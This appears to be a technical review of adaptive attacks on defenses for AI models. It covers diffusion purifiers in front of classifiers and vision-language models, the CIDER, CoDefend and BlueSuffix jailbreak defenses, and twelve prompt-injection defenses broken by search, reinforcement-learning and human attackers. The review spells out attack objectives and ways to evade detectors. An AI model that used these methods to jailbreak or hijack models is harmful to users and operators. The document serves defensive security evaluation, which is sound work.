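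Kassis and colleagues adopted this worst-of-ten count and added a majority vote over the ten labels, both as a possible defense and as a way to score attacks. They compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a larger classifier and 100 steps. They used DiffGrad to compute the gradients for every attack except the one that uses the identity approximation.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
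|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06% | 91.02% | 91.80% | 92.19% |
| Identity BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack with exact gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Identity BPDA overstates DiffPure's robustness most clearly under majority vote, where accuracy is 72% against identity BPDA but 39% against an attack that uses the exact gradient.

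DiffHammer reported 36.91% robust accuracy for DiffPure under ordinary PGD with supposedly exact gradients. Identity BPDA alone leaves 32.81%, but an approximate gradient should not give a stronger attack than an exact one. The two teams used different attack algorithms, so the four-point gap proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the fault that Kassis and colleagues found in the code.

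The worst-of-ten figures overstate the effect of the perturbations. The attack checks ten purifications at every step and stops at the first error, so an image that survives all 100 steps has been classified correctly about 1,000 times. Even an unattacked image that the system mislabels only once in every 100 purifications would almost never survive that many. The clean accuracy of 89.06% comes from a single purification of each image, so the drop to 17.19% reflects both the attack and the many more chances for an error. A control that purifies each unattacked image 1,000 times would separate the two effects. The majority vote is much less sensitive to these extra chances, so its accuracy of 39.45% is the better measure of the perturbations' effect.

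These percentages come from 256 test images, and Kassis and colleagues give no error bars, citing the amount of computation required. Sampling error alone could move 39.45% by about six points in either direction. The gap between exact gradients and BPDA is far larger than that, but some differences between the stronger attacks are not.

### The dispute over specialized attacks

DiffHammer and DiffAttack are both based on the assumption that an ordinary attack on a purifier needs modification. DiffHammer relies on the claim that the random paths through the purifier fall into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups, and that gradients from the non-vulnerable group mislead the attacker, so it concentrates on the vulnerable group. DiffAttack adds a loss meant to compensate for vanishing gradients. Kassis and colleagues argue that neither change is needed once the gradients are correct, and that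 both can weaken the attack.

The evidence against DiffAttack is fairly good. With the same gradients, DiffAttack matched the ordinary attack on DiffPure under a majority vote and beat it by six images out of 256 on GDMP. On ImageNet with a transformer classifier, it did worse, reducing accuracy to 42.21%, compared with 32.81% for the ordinary attack. DiffAttack's additional loss may help when the classification gradient is poor, the situation it was designed for.

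The case against DiffHammer is less convincing. Under the worst-of-ten count on DiffPure, it left 26 images correctly classified, compared with 44 for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences like this to random variation. With a majority vote on GDMP, DiffHammer left 65 images and the ordinary attack 43, and from this they conclude that DiffHammer performs significantly worse. The gaps are 18 and 22 images, each a little over twice its standard error if the runs are independent, so it is inconsistent to dismiss one and rely on the other. If both are real, DiffHammer helps when a single error is enough and can hurt when the attacker needs a majority. That would fit a method that concentrates on the most vulnerable paths, but two results on 256 images are not enough to confirm it. A tester should run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

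### What the theorem in *DiffBreak* establishes

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why purifiers fail. According to the theorem, an attack using averaged gradients optimizes the whole denoising process, "modifying the parameters" of the score network so that it produces images the classifier gets wrong. The network's weights do not change during the attack. The notation means that what the network computes at each step depends on the input, which the attacker controls.

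In the proof, the attacker's goal is the average probability of misclassification over all random paths through the purifier. The proof assumes that the functions involved are smooth, so the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients. Averaging many exact gradients therefore gives a sound estimate of the gradient the attacker wants. Following that estimate shifts the distribution of purified images, which refutes the view that a purifier is a fixed filter attackers can only evade.

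The theorem doesn't establish how far an attacker can shift the outputs with a perturbation of 8/255, or that the search will find a good perturbation, so the case that DiffPure is weak rests on the experiments. The same derivation would apply to a purifier that loses one point of accuracy under attack and to one that loses ninety. The theorem also doesn't prove that the score network is the weak point, because even a perfect purifier's outputs would depend on the input. It doesn't rule out the vulnerable and non-vulnerable paths that DiffHammer describes either, since a gradient can be correct on average while some paths contribute little to it.

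The argument relies only on the mathematics of diffusion, so Kassis and colleagues expect purifiers for speech and video to have the same vulnerability, but they tested only image classifiers.

### Smooth changes under a perceptual limit

Ordinary attacks make changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, which the purifier's noise hides fairly well. A smooth change is harder to hide because averaging over a patch of 25 pixels makes the noise five times smaller but leaves a uniform shift unchanged. Kassis and colleagues used this principle to build a low-frequency attack, adapting a method for removing watermarks from images.

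The attack adds a change $\delta$ to the image and passes the result through a series of filters, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbors. Each pixel has its own weights, and the attack learns them together with $\delta$. If $x'$ is the filtered image and $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong, the attack minimizes

$$\ell(x', y) + c\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') - 0.05,\ 0\big)$$

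LPIPS measures the distance between two images using a neural network's internal features and is designed to match human judgments of similarity. The second term heavily penalizes distances above 0.05, and the attack discards any image that remains over this limit.

This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to at most 3.13% (8 of 256 images) under a majority vote over 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and 8 purifications on ImageNet. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39%. Placing an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, as accuracy was 0.78%.

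These results do not refute DiffPure's claim for a budget of 8/255, because the attack uses a perceptual limit instead and may change individual pixels by much more. They do bear on the broader claim by Nie and colleagues that DiffPure defends against unseen kinds of attack. Nie and colleagues reported 55% accuracy against an attack that shifts pixels slightly out of position, but DiffPure failed almost completely against the low-frequency attack, which is another unseen kind. How serious this is depends on whether people would notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues took the perceptual threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and showed example images, but they did not run a study with human viewers. They did reject the pixel-shifting attack for ImageNet because it visibly distorted larger pictures when it had to beat a majority vote.

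### Repaired and newer purifiers

Majority voting over repeated purifications is the simplest repair. Under norm-bounded attacks, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 39.45% with ten purifications to 47.72% with 128, even though the attacker also averaged over 128 draws. Purifying one small image this way took about 26.5 seconds of GPU time, compared with 5.3 seconds for a single purification. Lee and Kim propose purifying in several rounds with a gradual noise schedule, and report a large gain in robustness under the attack they recommend.

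MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported accuracy above 92% under adaptive attacks. An attacker can influence the output only through the guidance, and earlier software omitted that part of the gradient. Kassis and colleagues restored it and used 128 draws. They measured accuracies of 2.73% and 4.3% on two classifiers when one misclassified draw counted as a failure, and 25.78% and 27.73% under a majority vote. Under the majority vote, MimicDiffusion was weaker than DiffPure.

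In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model), which retrains the diffusion model to turn noised adversarial images back into their clean originals, whereas DiffPure's model was trained only on clean images. They report better robustness than DiffPure under stronger adaptive attacks than those first used to test DiffPure. Training on attacked images may bring back adversarial training's weakness against unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. The smooth changes of the low-frequency attack would test that directly, but Kassis and colleagues did not include ADBM in their experiments.

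*NADD* (2026), a newer purifier, amplifies the noise used in purification. More noise would hide more of the perturbation and make an attacker's gradients more variable, so a fair test would need more noise draws per attack step.

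## CIDER and CoDefend: purification in front of a vision-language model

When a purifier feeds a VLM instead of a classifier, the attacker wants the model to produce certain text, such as a false caption or an answer to a harmful request that its safety training should make it refuse. Eliciting such an answer is called a jailbreak. Attacks with accurate gradients broke DiffPure in front of classifiers, but three purifying defenses for VLMs were published without a comparable test.

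### Three uses of a purifier

CIDER uses purification to detect attacks. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, observed that images optimized for jailbreaking tend to resemble harmful requests. Encoders turn the image and the request into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the cosine similarity between the two is higher for an attacked image than for a clean one. Denoising the image lowers it again. CIDER runs a diffusion denoiser for 350 iterations, computes a new image embedding every 50, and refuses the request if, at any of these checkpoints $k$,

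$$\cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{img}}) - \cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{img}}^{(k)}) > \tau$$

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold τ so that 95% of clean images pass. When an image passes, the VLM receives the original and CIDER discards the denoised copies. They also tried sending the VLM the denoised image instead of refusing, which kept the model useful but lost much of the protection.

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, gives the VLM the purified image. Its purifier is a diffusion-based image editor, fine-tuned on pairs of attacked and clean images to follow an instruction to remove adversarial noise. A language model then writes a short prefix for the user's question. This model was trained on prefixes that a gradient search had found to help two open VLMs answer correctly.

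BlueSuffix (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cleans the image with DiffPure's published diffusion model and has a large language model rewrite the text. A small language model then adds a suffix to the rewritten text. The suffix model was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a judge model classified the VLM's answer as harmless and 0 otherwise.

| Defense | Attacks tested | VLMs | Reported result | Attacker who knows the defense |
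|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Jailbreak images from two optimization methods | LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL, GPT-4V | 80% detected with the first method; ASR down from 60% to 0% on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4 | Not tested |
| CoDefend | Four attacks on captions and answers, no jailbreaks | BLIP, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 | 0% ASR for the two attacks with a chosen target | Not tested |
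| BlueSuffix | Six jailbreak attacks on the image, the text or both | LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% ASR for image-only and text-only attacks; down from 61% to 4.7% on LLaVA for BAP, which alters both | Attack repeated on purified inputs: 5.6% ASR |

### How much the figures support

CIDER's main result depends on very few attack images. Xu and colleagues describe 800 pairs made from 160 harmful queries, which implies five images. There may have been only four, because percentages such as 79.69% match a whole number of pairs out of 640 but not out of 800. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how CIDER handles new images than of how it handles these few images across many queries. However, CIDER caught 94% of pairs from the second attack method, and *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a separate benchmark, found it the strongest of the defenses tested against optimized images.

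CIDER also reduced VLMs' scores on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual skills, by about 30%, even though its threshold lets 95% of clean images through. This is probably because Xu and colleagues set the threshold using clean images paired with unrelated harmful queries. An ordinary question is about the image, so the two start out similar, and denoising can reduce that similarity by blurring the relevant details. CIDER would treat that drop as a sign of attack.

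CoDefend and DiffPure both had a 0% attack success rate in the same tests, but they differed in how well the VLM answered questions about the cleaned images. With BLIP-2 under one attack, accuracy was 31% without a defense, 47% with DiffPure, 63% with CoDefend's purifier, and 66% with the purifier and prefix together. These percentages fit a test set of 32 images, in which case the prefix added one correct answer. Zhu and colleagues also trained on one attack and tested on others, with over a hundred images per test. The prefix lowered BLIP's accuracy under all three unfamiliar attacks, in one case from 64% to 56%, below the 62% BLIP achieved with no defense.

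DiffPure looks much weaker in BlueSuffix's evaluation, where it reduced the success rate of one image jailbreak on LLaVA only from 75% to 45%. The attack's goal probably explains part of the difference. A model rarely produces an attacker's chosen caption by accident, but a weakly trained model may answer harmful requests without any perturbation. LLaVA answered 34% of one set of harmful requests when they were paired with clean images. A purifier cannot prevent those answers, and it also leaves legible harmful text in an image intact. An evaluation of the purifier should therefore compare the attack's success rate with that of the same requests paired with clean images.

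Much of BlueSuffix's protection comes from its text components. Rewriting the text and adding the suffix worked better than rewriting the text and purifying the image. The suffix model was trained on BAP jailbreaks from the same benchmark used in the main test. On a different set of requests, BAP succeeded 7% of the time on LLaVA and 15% on MiniGPT-4, compared with about 80% on each without the defense.

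Of the three teams, only Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defense. This attacker applies BAP again to the purified image and rewritten text, and BlueSuffix then purifies the result again. Attack success on LLaVA rose from 4.65% to 5.64%, which they take as evidence of strong robustness. But they don't describe passing gradients through the purifier or optimizing against the suffix model. If the attack optimizes the new perturbation without accounting for the purifier, the purifier can remove it just as it removed the first. The small rise shows that repeating BAP barely helps the attacker, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed end-to-end attack would be.

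### The missing audit

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys fifty papers on diffusion models in attacks and defenses, covering work through May 2026. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack that differentiates through CoDefend's purifier the way Kang and colleagues differentiated through DiffPure. The survey does not include CIDER or BlueSuffix.

Two other tests come closer, but neither covers these three defenses. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated other diffusion purifiers in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM acting as a shopping agent. It also cites PureProof, an attack on VLMs behind DiffPure and GDMP. PureProof is relevant to BlueSuffix's image purifier, which is DiffPure's model, but not to the rewritten text or the suffix. There still appears to be no audit of the complete defenses.

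Given the classifier results, the designers of CoDefend and BlueSuffix can't assume that their diffusion purifiers will stop an informed attacker. But those results don't show that a perturbation that survives purification can make a VLM write a particular harmful answer. Most of the classifier attacks needed only some wrong label, which is an easier goal. The results are even weaker evidence about CIDER, whose VLM never receives the purified image. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on detectors are a closer precedent for CIDER.

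Experiments on VLMs show that knowing the preprocessor can help an attacker. Lin and colleagues cite PRAC, an attack on shopping agents that use Qwen3-VL. Its success rate fell from 93.3% without a defense to 21.6% when the system compressed images as JPEGs. Optimizing the attack through the compression raised the rate to 53.3%, so testing only the original attack would have considerably overstated the protection. However, JPEG compression is much easier to attack through than a diffusion purifier.

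### What an audit would contain

For CoDefend and BlueSuffix, a tester can extend the EOT objective for text output. Let $y_1,\dots,y_m$ be the tokens of a target answer, $x$ the image, δ the perturbation and $q$ the user's text. The attack minimizes

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\big(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,P_\omega(x+\delta),\,R_\omega(q)\big)\Big]$$

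$P$ is the purifier, $R$ is whatever the defense does to the text, and ω is the randomness in both. The gradient for δ runs from the target's probability back through the language model, the vision encoder, and every denoising step. Checkpointing makes backpropagation through the denoising steps fit in memory. CoDefend's purifier works on a compressed version of the image, so the gradient must also pass through the networks that compress and restore it.

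The text needs a different method because the rewriting step is non-differentiable. The tester can hold the rewritten text fixed while updating the image, then try new wordings of $q$ and keep any that lower the loss. Each new wording has to go through the real rewriter, and if the rewriter's outputs vary, the tester has to average over several of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed expect that an effective attack on CoDefend would have to change both inputs, since its prefix depends on the user's question.

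The final score varies between runs because the purifier adds fresh noise and the VLM samples its words. Suppose a perturbation survives half of all purifications, and the VLM then gives the harmful answer 40% of the time. An attempt that runs both steps succeeds 20% of the time, so at least one of ten such attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A tester who purified the image once and sampled ten answers from that copy would find a success only about 50% of the time. The test should rerun the purifier for every attempt if the deployed system does.

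CIDER needs a constrained attack. Its VLM receives the original image, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive denoising. It only has to keep the similarity from dropping too far:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_k\big[\cos(E_{\text{text}},E(x+\delta))-\cos(E_{\text{text}},E(D_k(x+\delta)))\big]\le\tau$$

$L$ is the loss on the VLM's target text, $E$ is the image encoder, and $D_k$ is the denoiser after $k$ iterations. The tester can add a penalty to the loss whenever the drop exceeds τ, with a small safety margin, and count only images that pass the real threshold.

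An attacker could meet the constraint by keeping the attacked image's similarity to the request as low as a clean image's, which may not require a gradient through the denoiser. The central question for CIDER is whether such an image can still jailbreak the VLM, since Xu and colleagues believe that optimized images work by carrying the content of harmful requests. Their results suggest that an image can meet the constraint and still jailbreak at least one model. On MiniGPT-4, 9% of the pairs succeeded with CIDER in place, although nobody had optimized them to evade it.

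Some purifiers also set the amount of noise for each image. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu et al., 2025) introduces DiffCAP, which adds noise in steps until the embeddings of two successive versions of the image are similar enough, then denoises. An audit should test whether an attacker can trigger this stopping rule early, so that the purifier adds too little noise to hide the perturbation.

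The usual checks on a failed attack also apply. Lin and colleagues, for example, run their adaptive attack through the defense for 60 iterations, then continue to 180 to see whether it has converged.

### What it would cost

The estimates below use Lin and colleagues' timings of single purifications and assume 1,280 gradients per image, as in Kassis and colleagues' attack on DiffPure. A gradient with checkpointing takes perhaps three times as long as one purification. The estimates exclude the VLM's own computation.

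| Purifier and input | Time per purification | Time for 1,280 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Four denoising evaluations, image reduced to 256 × 256 pixels | 0.29 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Four denoising evaluations, full web page | 1.05 seconds | About 1 hour |
| 200 denoising steps, full web page | 45.57 seconds | 2 days |

An attack with a text target may take longer. Sun and colleagues ran 8,000 steps in their failed attack on SmoothVLM. With ten random draws per step, 8,000 steps would take about three days against the purifier in the second row. These figures assume one purification at a time, and batching would reduce them. For a slow purifier, the tester could compute the gradients with Lee and Kim's surrogate process.

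An ordinary research group could do all of this, at least for a small set of images. An attacker may spend even less effort per request, because one jailbreak image can work with many requests.

### Attackers without gradients

Defenders can reply that many real attackers will never compute these gradients. An online seller may know which open VLM a shopping agent uses but not that a purifier cleans its screenshots. Lin and colleagues tested this case. Their attacker changed the photo of one product by up to 64/255 per color value, a visible amount, and made the change robust to compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The agent still chose correctly on 85% of 60 pages when a diffusion purifier with four denoising evaluations cleaned the screenshots. It chose correctly on at most 40% with simpler transformations that lowered clean accuracy no more than the purifier did.

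The purifier lowered accuracy on clean pages by only 3 points. Shrinking images to the diffusion model's own resolution before purifying them, as many purifiers do, lowered scores on questions about text in photographs by 36 points, compared with 4 points at full resolution. A defense that makes labels unreadable would be of little use for this task.

The 85% figure depends on what the attacker prepares for. Lin and colleagues showed the same dependence with JPEG compression at a quality setting of 20. When they added an attack prepared for that setting among others, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 58.5%, although the attack still did not target the specific defense. An attacker could likewise prepare an attack using a public diffusion model without knowing which purifier a company uses. An audit could measure how well such an attack transfers to CoDefend's fine-tuned purifier, alongside the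 full white-box attack.

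## Twelve language-model defenses attacked without gradients

A tester who has no usable gradient can still submit an input, look at the output and choose the next input accordingly. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, nearly all of them this way, in a paper that came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security 2026. All twelve defenses protect language models against hostile text, and none handles images or sound, so the results don't measure the robustness of a purifier or any other component in front of a VLM. The method carries over to such systems more easily than the results do, because it needs only a score for each attempt, whatever components the system contains.

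Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Others target prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email. Nasr and colleagues sort the defenses into four families. Prompting defenses add to or rearrange the model's instructions, and training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Secret-knowledge defenses run a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The fourth family is filters, and the attacks got past all four that the study tested. The table covers the other eight defenses.

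| Defense | Family | How it works | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | 47% to 99%, depending on the model (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 69% to 100% (search) |
| RPO | Prompting | Adds a prompt that an optimizer has tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
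| Circuit Breakers | Training | Fine-tunes the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| StruQ | Training | Fine-tunes the model to resist instructions hidden in data | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Does the same for agents that use tools | 96% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Checks whether a second model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
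| MELON | Secret knowledge | Runs the agent again with a dummy task and flags tool calls that recur | 71% to 95% (search) |

Nasr and colleagues tested each defense on its own benchmark where they could, using the attack they expected to work best against it, so the attack success rates are not a ranking of the defenses.

### Propose, score, select, update

Every attack in the study repeatedly proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones and updates whatever generates the next batch. The four kinds of attacker differ mainly in the source of their candidates and how much information the score provides.

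The gradient attacker needs white-box access. It computes how the loss changes with each token's embedding, looks for real tokens that lie in a helpful direction, tries them and keeps the best. However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The standard version of this method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attack only against RPO, and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

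The reinforcement-learning attacker is itself a language model. It makes five attempts per session, each time submitting a candidate and receiving the system's answer and a score. The best score counts. After 32 sessions per task, a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make its better attempts more likely.

The score has to reflect everything the attack must achieve. Data Sentinel checks an input by having a second model read it and repeat a secret key, so a successful injection must hijack the main model without disturbing the second one. The attacker was rewarded for making this sum small:

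$$\mathrm{PPL}(\text{target answer}) + 1.5\cdot\mathrm{PPL}(\text{secret key})$$

PPL is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The first term comes from the main model and the second from the checking model. Computing them requires the models' probabilities, so this attack needs no gradients but does need more than the final text. Almost all of its early attempts failed. Midway through training, a few attempts partly succeeded, and the attack then improved quickly. It eventually redirected the system to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about what it achieves on an undefended model.

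The search attacker keeps its weights fixed and evolves a pool of candidate texts. A language model reads a sample of past attempts with their scores and writes eight new ones. To keep the pool varied, the algorithm divides it into cells by length and diversity and stores only the best candidate in each. The system may reveal only whether an attempt succeeded. Nasr and colleagues note that such a yes/no score reduces the method to random search, since the algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They therefore had another language model read the system's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10, then gave both the grade and the output to the model that writes the candidates.

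Human attackers follow the same loop, using their own judgment instead of the algorithm. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised. Shorter successful entries earned more points, so people kept refining attacks that already worked.

### What the static test had measured

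To test defenses against prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues mostly used AgentDojo, which simulates office and travel tasks for agents with tools. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with a search of up to 800 queries on 80 tasks. Each cell gives the template's success first and the search's second.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
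| None added | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 100% | 5% / 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 28% / 99% | 1% / 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 25% / 100% | 4% / 99% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 23% / 95% | 0% / 84% |

The most striking result is for Spotlighting, where attack success rose from 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% is mostly due to the underlying model, MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already fine-tuned against injections, which let through only 5% of static attacks without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static attack success rate by only two points. Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even with no defense, so the static test couldn't have detected a benefit from any defense on that model.

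MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% attack success on the static benchmark, but search reached 96%. The training slowed the attack somewhat, as successful searches needed a median of 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 14 against the ordinary Llama model. Nasr and colleagues compare the training defenses with early attempts to train image classifiers on a fixed set of perturbed images, which also failed against new attacks. Adversarial training, which generates new attacks as the model trains, held up better.

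The attack success rate above 95% reported for both prompting defenses doesn't hold for every model. Against GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded on 47% of tasks with Spotlighting and 75% without it. That 28-point gap is larger than sampling error on 80 tasks would explain, although results also vary a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect several parallel runs to achieve a high rate on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

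MELON depends on the attacker not knowing its dummy task, which asks the agent to summarize what its tools returned. A search attack with no information about the defense still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama, because some injections happened to trigger the malicious action only in the first run. When the attacker had the paper and the code, it searched for such injections deliberately and succeeded 95% of the time.

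The study deliberately excluded defenses in which an agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text. An injection can't change such a plan, so the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only a limited range of tasks, but they are an exception to any claim that a thorough search can defeat every defense against prompt injection.

### People against the search algorithm

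The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios, and the search succeeded on 20 of them (69%) after 800 queries. The human group succeeded on all 29 and used fewer queries overall. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

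Competitors produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Success rates per submission are harder to interpret because the prizes encouraged people to resubmit shortened versions of a working attack, so one discovery could add many successes. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it, but this does not show that Spotlighting helps attackers. On a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%, yet competitors beat every challenge in the contest. The 0.4% rate matters mainly to a defender who limits the number of attempts.

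### Estimating an image gradient from scores

An image attacker can run the same loop on pixels. If the system returns a score $f(x)$, such as the probability of a wrong label, the slope at one color value follows from two queries:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ selects the $i$-th color value and $h$ is a small step. The queries run through the complete, real system, so no component has to be differentiable. But the step must be large enough to change the defense's output. In the earlier example, a defense rounds a pixel of 0.52 to 4/7. With $h=0.01$, both queries still round to 4/7 and the estimated slope is zero. With $h=0.03$, the values 0.55 and 0.49 round to 4/7 and 3/7, and the estimate is about −4.8. The classifier's own slope was −2, so the estimate has the wrong size but the right sign, and PGD uses only the sign.

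The difficulty is the number of pixels. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 color values, so one complete gradient takes 393,216 queries, two per value. A hundred attack steps would take more than 39 million. The fastest purifier considered for CoDefend's audit takes 0.29 seconds per image, so a single step would require 32 hours of purification. Backpropagation with checkpointing gives the gradient in about one second.

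Attackers economize by changing all the pixels at once along $q$ random directions $u_j$, each scaled by a small σ:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_j)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u_j$$

This takes $q+1$ queries. With 100 directions, one step behind the same purifier takes about 30 seconds. The estimate is poor. Its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/d}$ for $d$ color values, or 0.02 here, so a step increases the loss about 2% as fast as a step of the same length along the true gradient. If the attacker changes the image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, only 3,072 values remain, and a step increases the loss about 18% as fast as the best blockwise step of the same length. As with the low-frequency attack on DiffPure, these changes are also harder for a purifier's noise to hide.

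Randomized defenses further increase the computation an attack needs. Suppose two candidate images differ by 0.001 in average score, and each image's score varies between purifications with a standard deviation of 0.05. To measure the difference with a standard error of half its size, the attacker must purify each image 20,000 times.

Random search does not use gradients. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the score improves, using one query per try. AutoAttack includes an attack of this kind. An attacker who sees only the final label can use a decision-only attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the system and moves it toward the original while the label stays wrong. Halving the search interval twenty times locates the point where the label changes to within a millionth of the starting distance. The attacker then tests small random changes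 around that point to find a direction that leads closer to the original. A randomized defense interferes with this because the point where the label changes shifts with each random draw.

VLMs return text, so a tester who needs a score has to construct one, for example by measuring how similar the answer is to a target text. *MMJ-Bench* included AttackVLM, a method that estimates gradients from repeated queries. Its average success rate over six VLMs was 38%, as measured with the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognize harmful answers, compared with 42% for an attack that used white-box gradients from substitute models. JailGuard reduced AttackVLM's average to 20%, but the benchmark generates its attack images before applying any defense, so the attack was not adapted to JailGuard.

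Query attacks are practical against small images and fast, deterministic defenses, but take a lot of compute against a random purifier. They are still worth running as a check, since a black-box attack that beats the white-box one is a sign of obfuscated gradients. Text search needs far fewer attempts than random pixel changes because a language model can guide the search toward rewordings that are likely to matter.

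### Legible content behind a purifier

Semantic attacks avoid searching over pixels by putting the attack in content that a person could read. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of DiffPure's noise at each pixel, whereas the difference between a black letter and a white background is about six standard deviations at every pixel of the stroke. The purifier is built to restore probable images, and an image of large, clear writing is probable whatever the writing means.

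In practice, text doesn't always survive purification. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) found that DiffPure stopped nearly all prompt injection through images but severely corrupted text in ordinary pictures. Scores on the MM-Vet skills test dropped most on questions that require reading. In one example, the model could no longer identify the fourth step in a drawing guide. A purifier may therefore block written attacks by making text unreadable, including harmless labels and price lists. The tests on shopping agents showed that purifying at full resolution preserves small text much better, but there is no reason to expect it to preserve only harmless text.

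Few studies have directly tested diffusion purifiers on typographic jailbreaks, which show a request as printed words. MMJ-Bench tested CIDER only on optimized images, and Fu and colleagues left jailbreak benchmarks out of their work on DiffCAP. The closest results come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested DiffPure's purifier without the text components of BlueSuffix. On LLaVA, it reduced the success rate of BAP, which combines a perturbed image with a rewritten request, from 61% to 32%. The success rate of an attack that only appends text to the request fell from 60% to 59%. BAP's images are not typographic, but both results are consistent with the expectation that a purifier removes the pixel part of an attack and leaves the wording unchanged.

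Tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, show a similar limit. *SoK* (2024) reports that an attack on the image alone cut a retrieval score from 0.779 to 0.288, and the best of seven defenses restored it fully. When the attack changed image and text together, the score fell to 0.066 and the best defense recovered only 0.518.

MMJ-Bench tested JailGuard with random rotations on images made by the method of *FigStep* (2023), which renders a request as text in a picture. JailGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 25% to 12%. Comparing these averages with the MM-Vet scores shows a pattern that isn't visible in the averages alone.

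| Model | FigStep success, no defense | FigStep success, JailGuard | MM-Vet score, no defense | MM-Vet score, JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.5% | 38.5% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26.5% | 23.5% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-VL | 42.0% | 9.0% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| InstructBLIP | 14.0% | 0% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 6.0% | 0% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 11.5% | 1.0% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

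Where JailGuard stopped most of the typographic attacks, the model also lost much of its ordinary usefulness, probably because JailGuard refused many harmless questions. The two LLaVA models kept nearly all their ordinary ability, but JailGuard lowered the attack's success rate on them by only 12 and 3 points.

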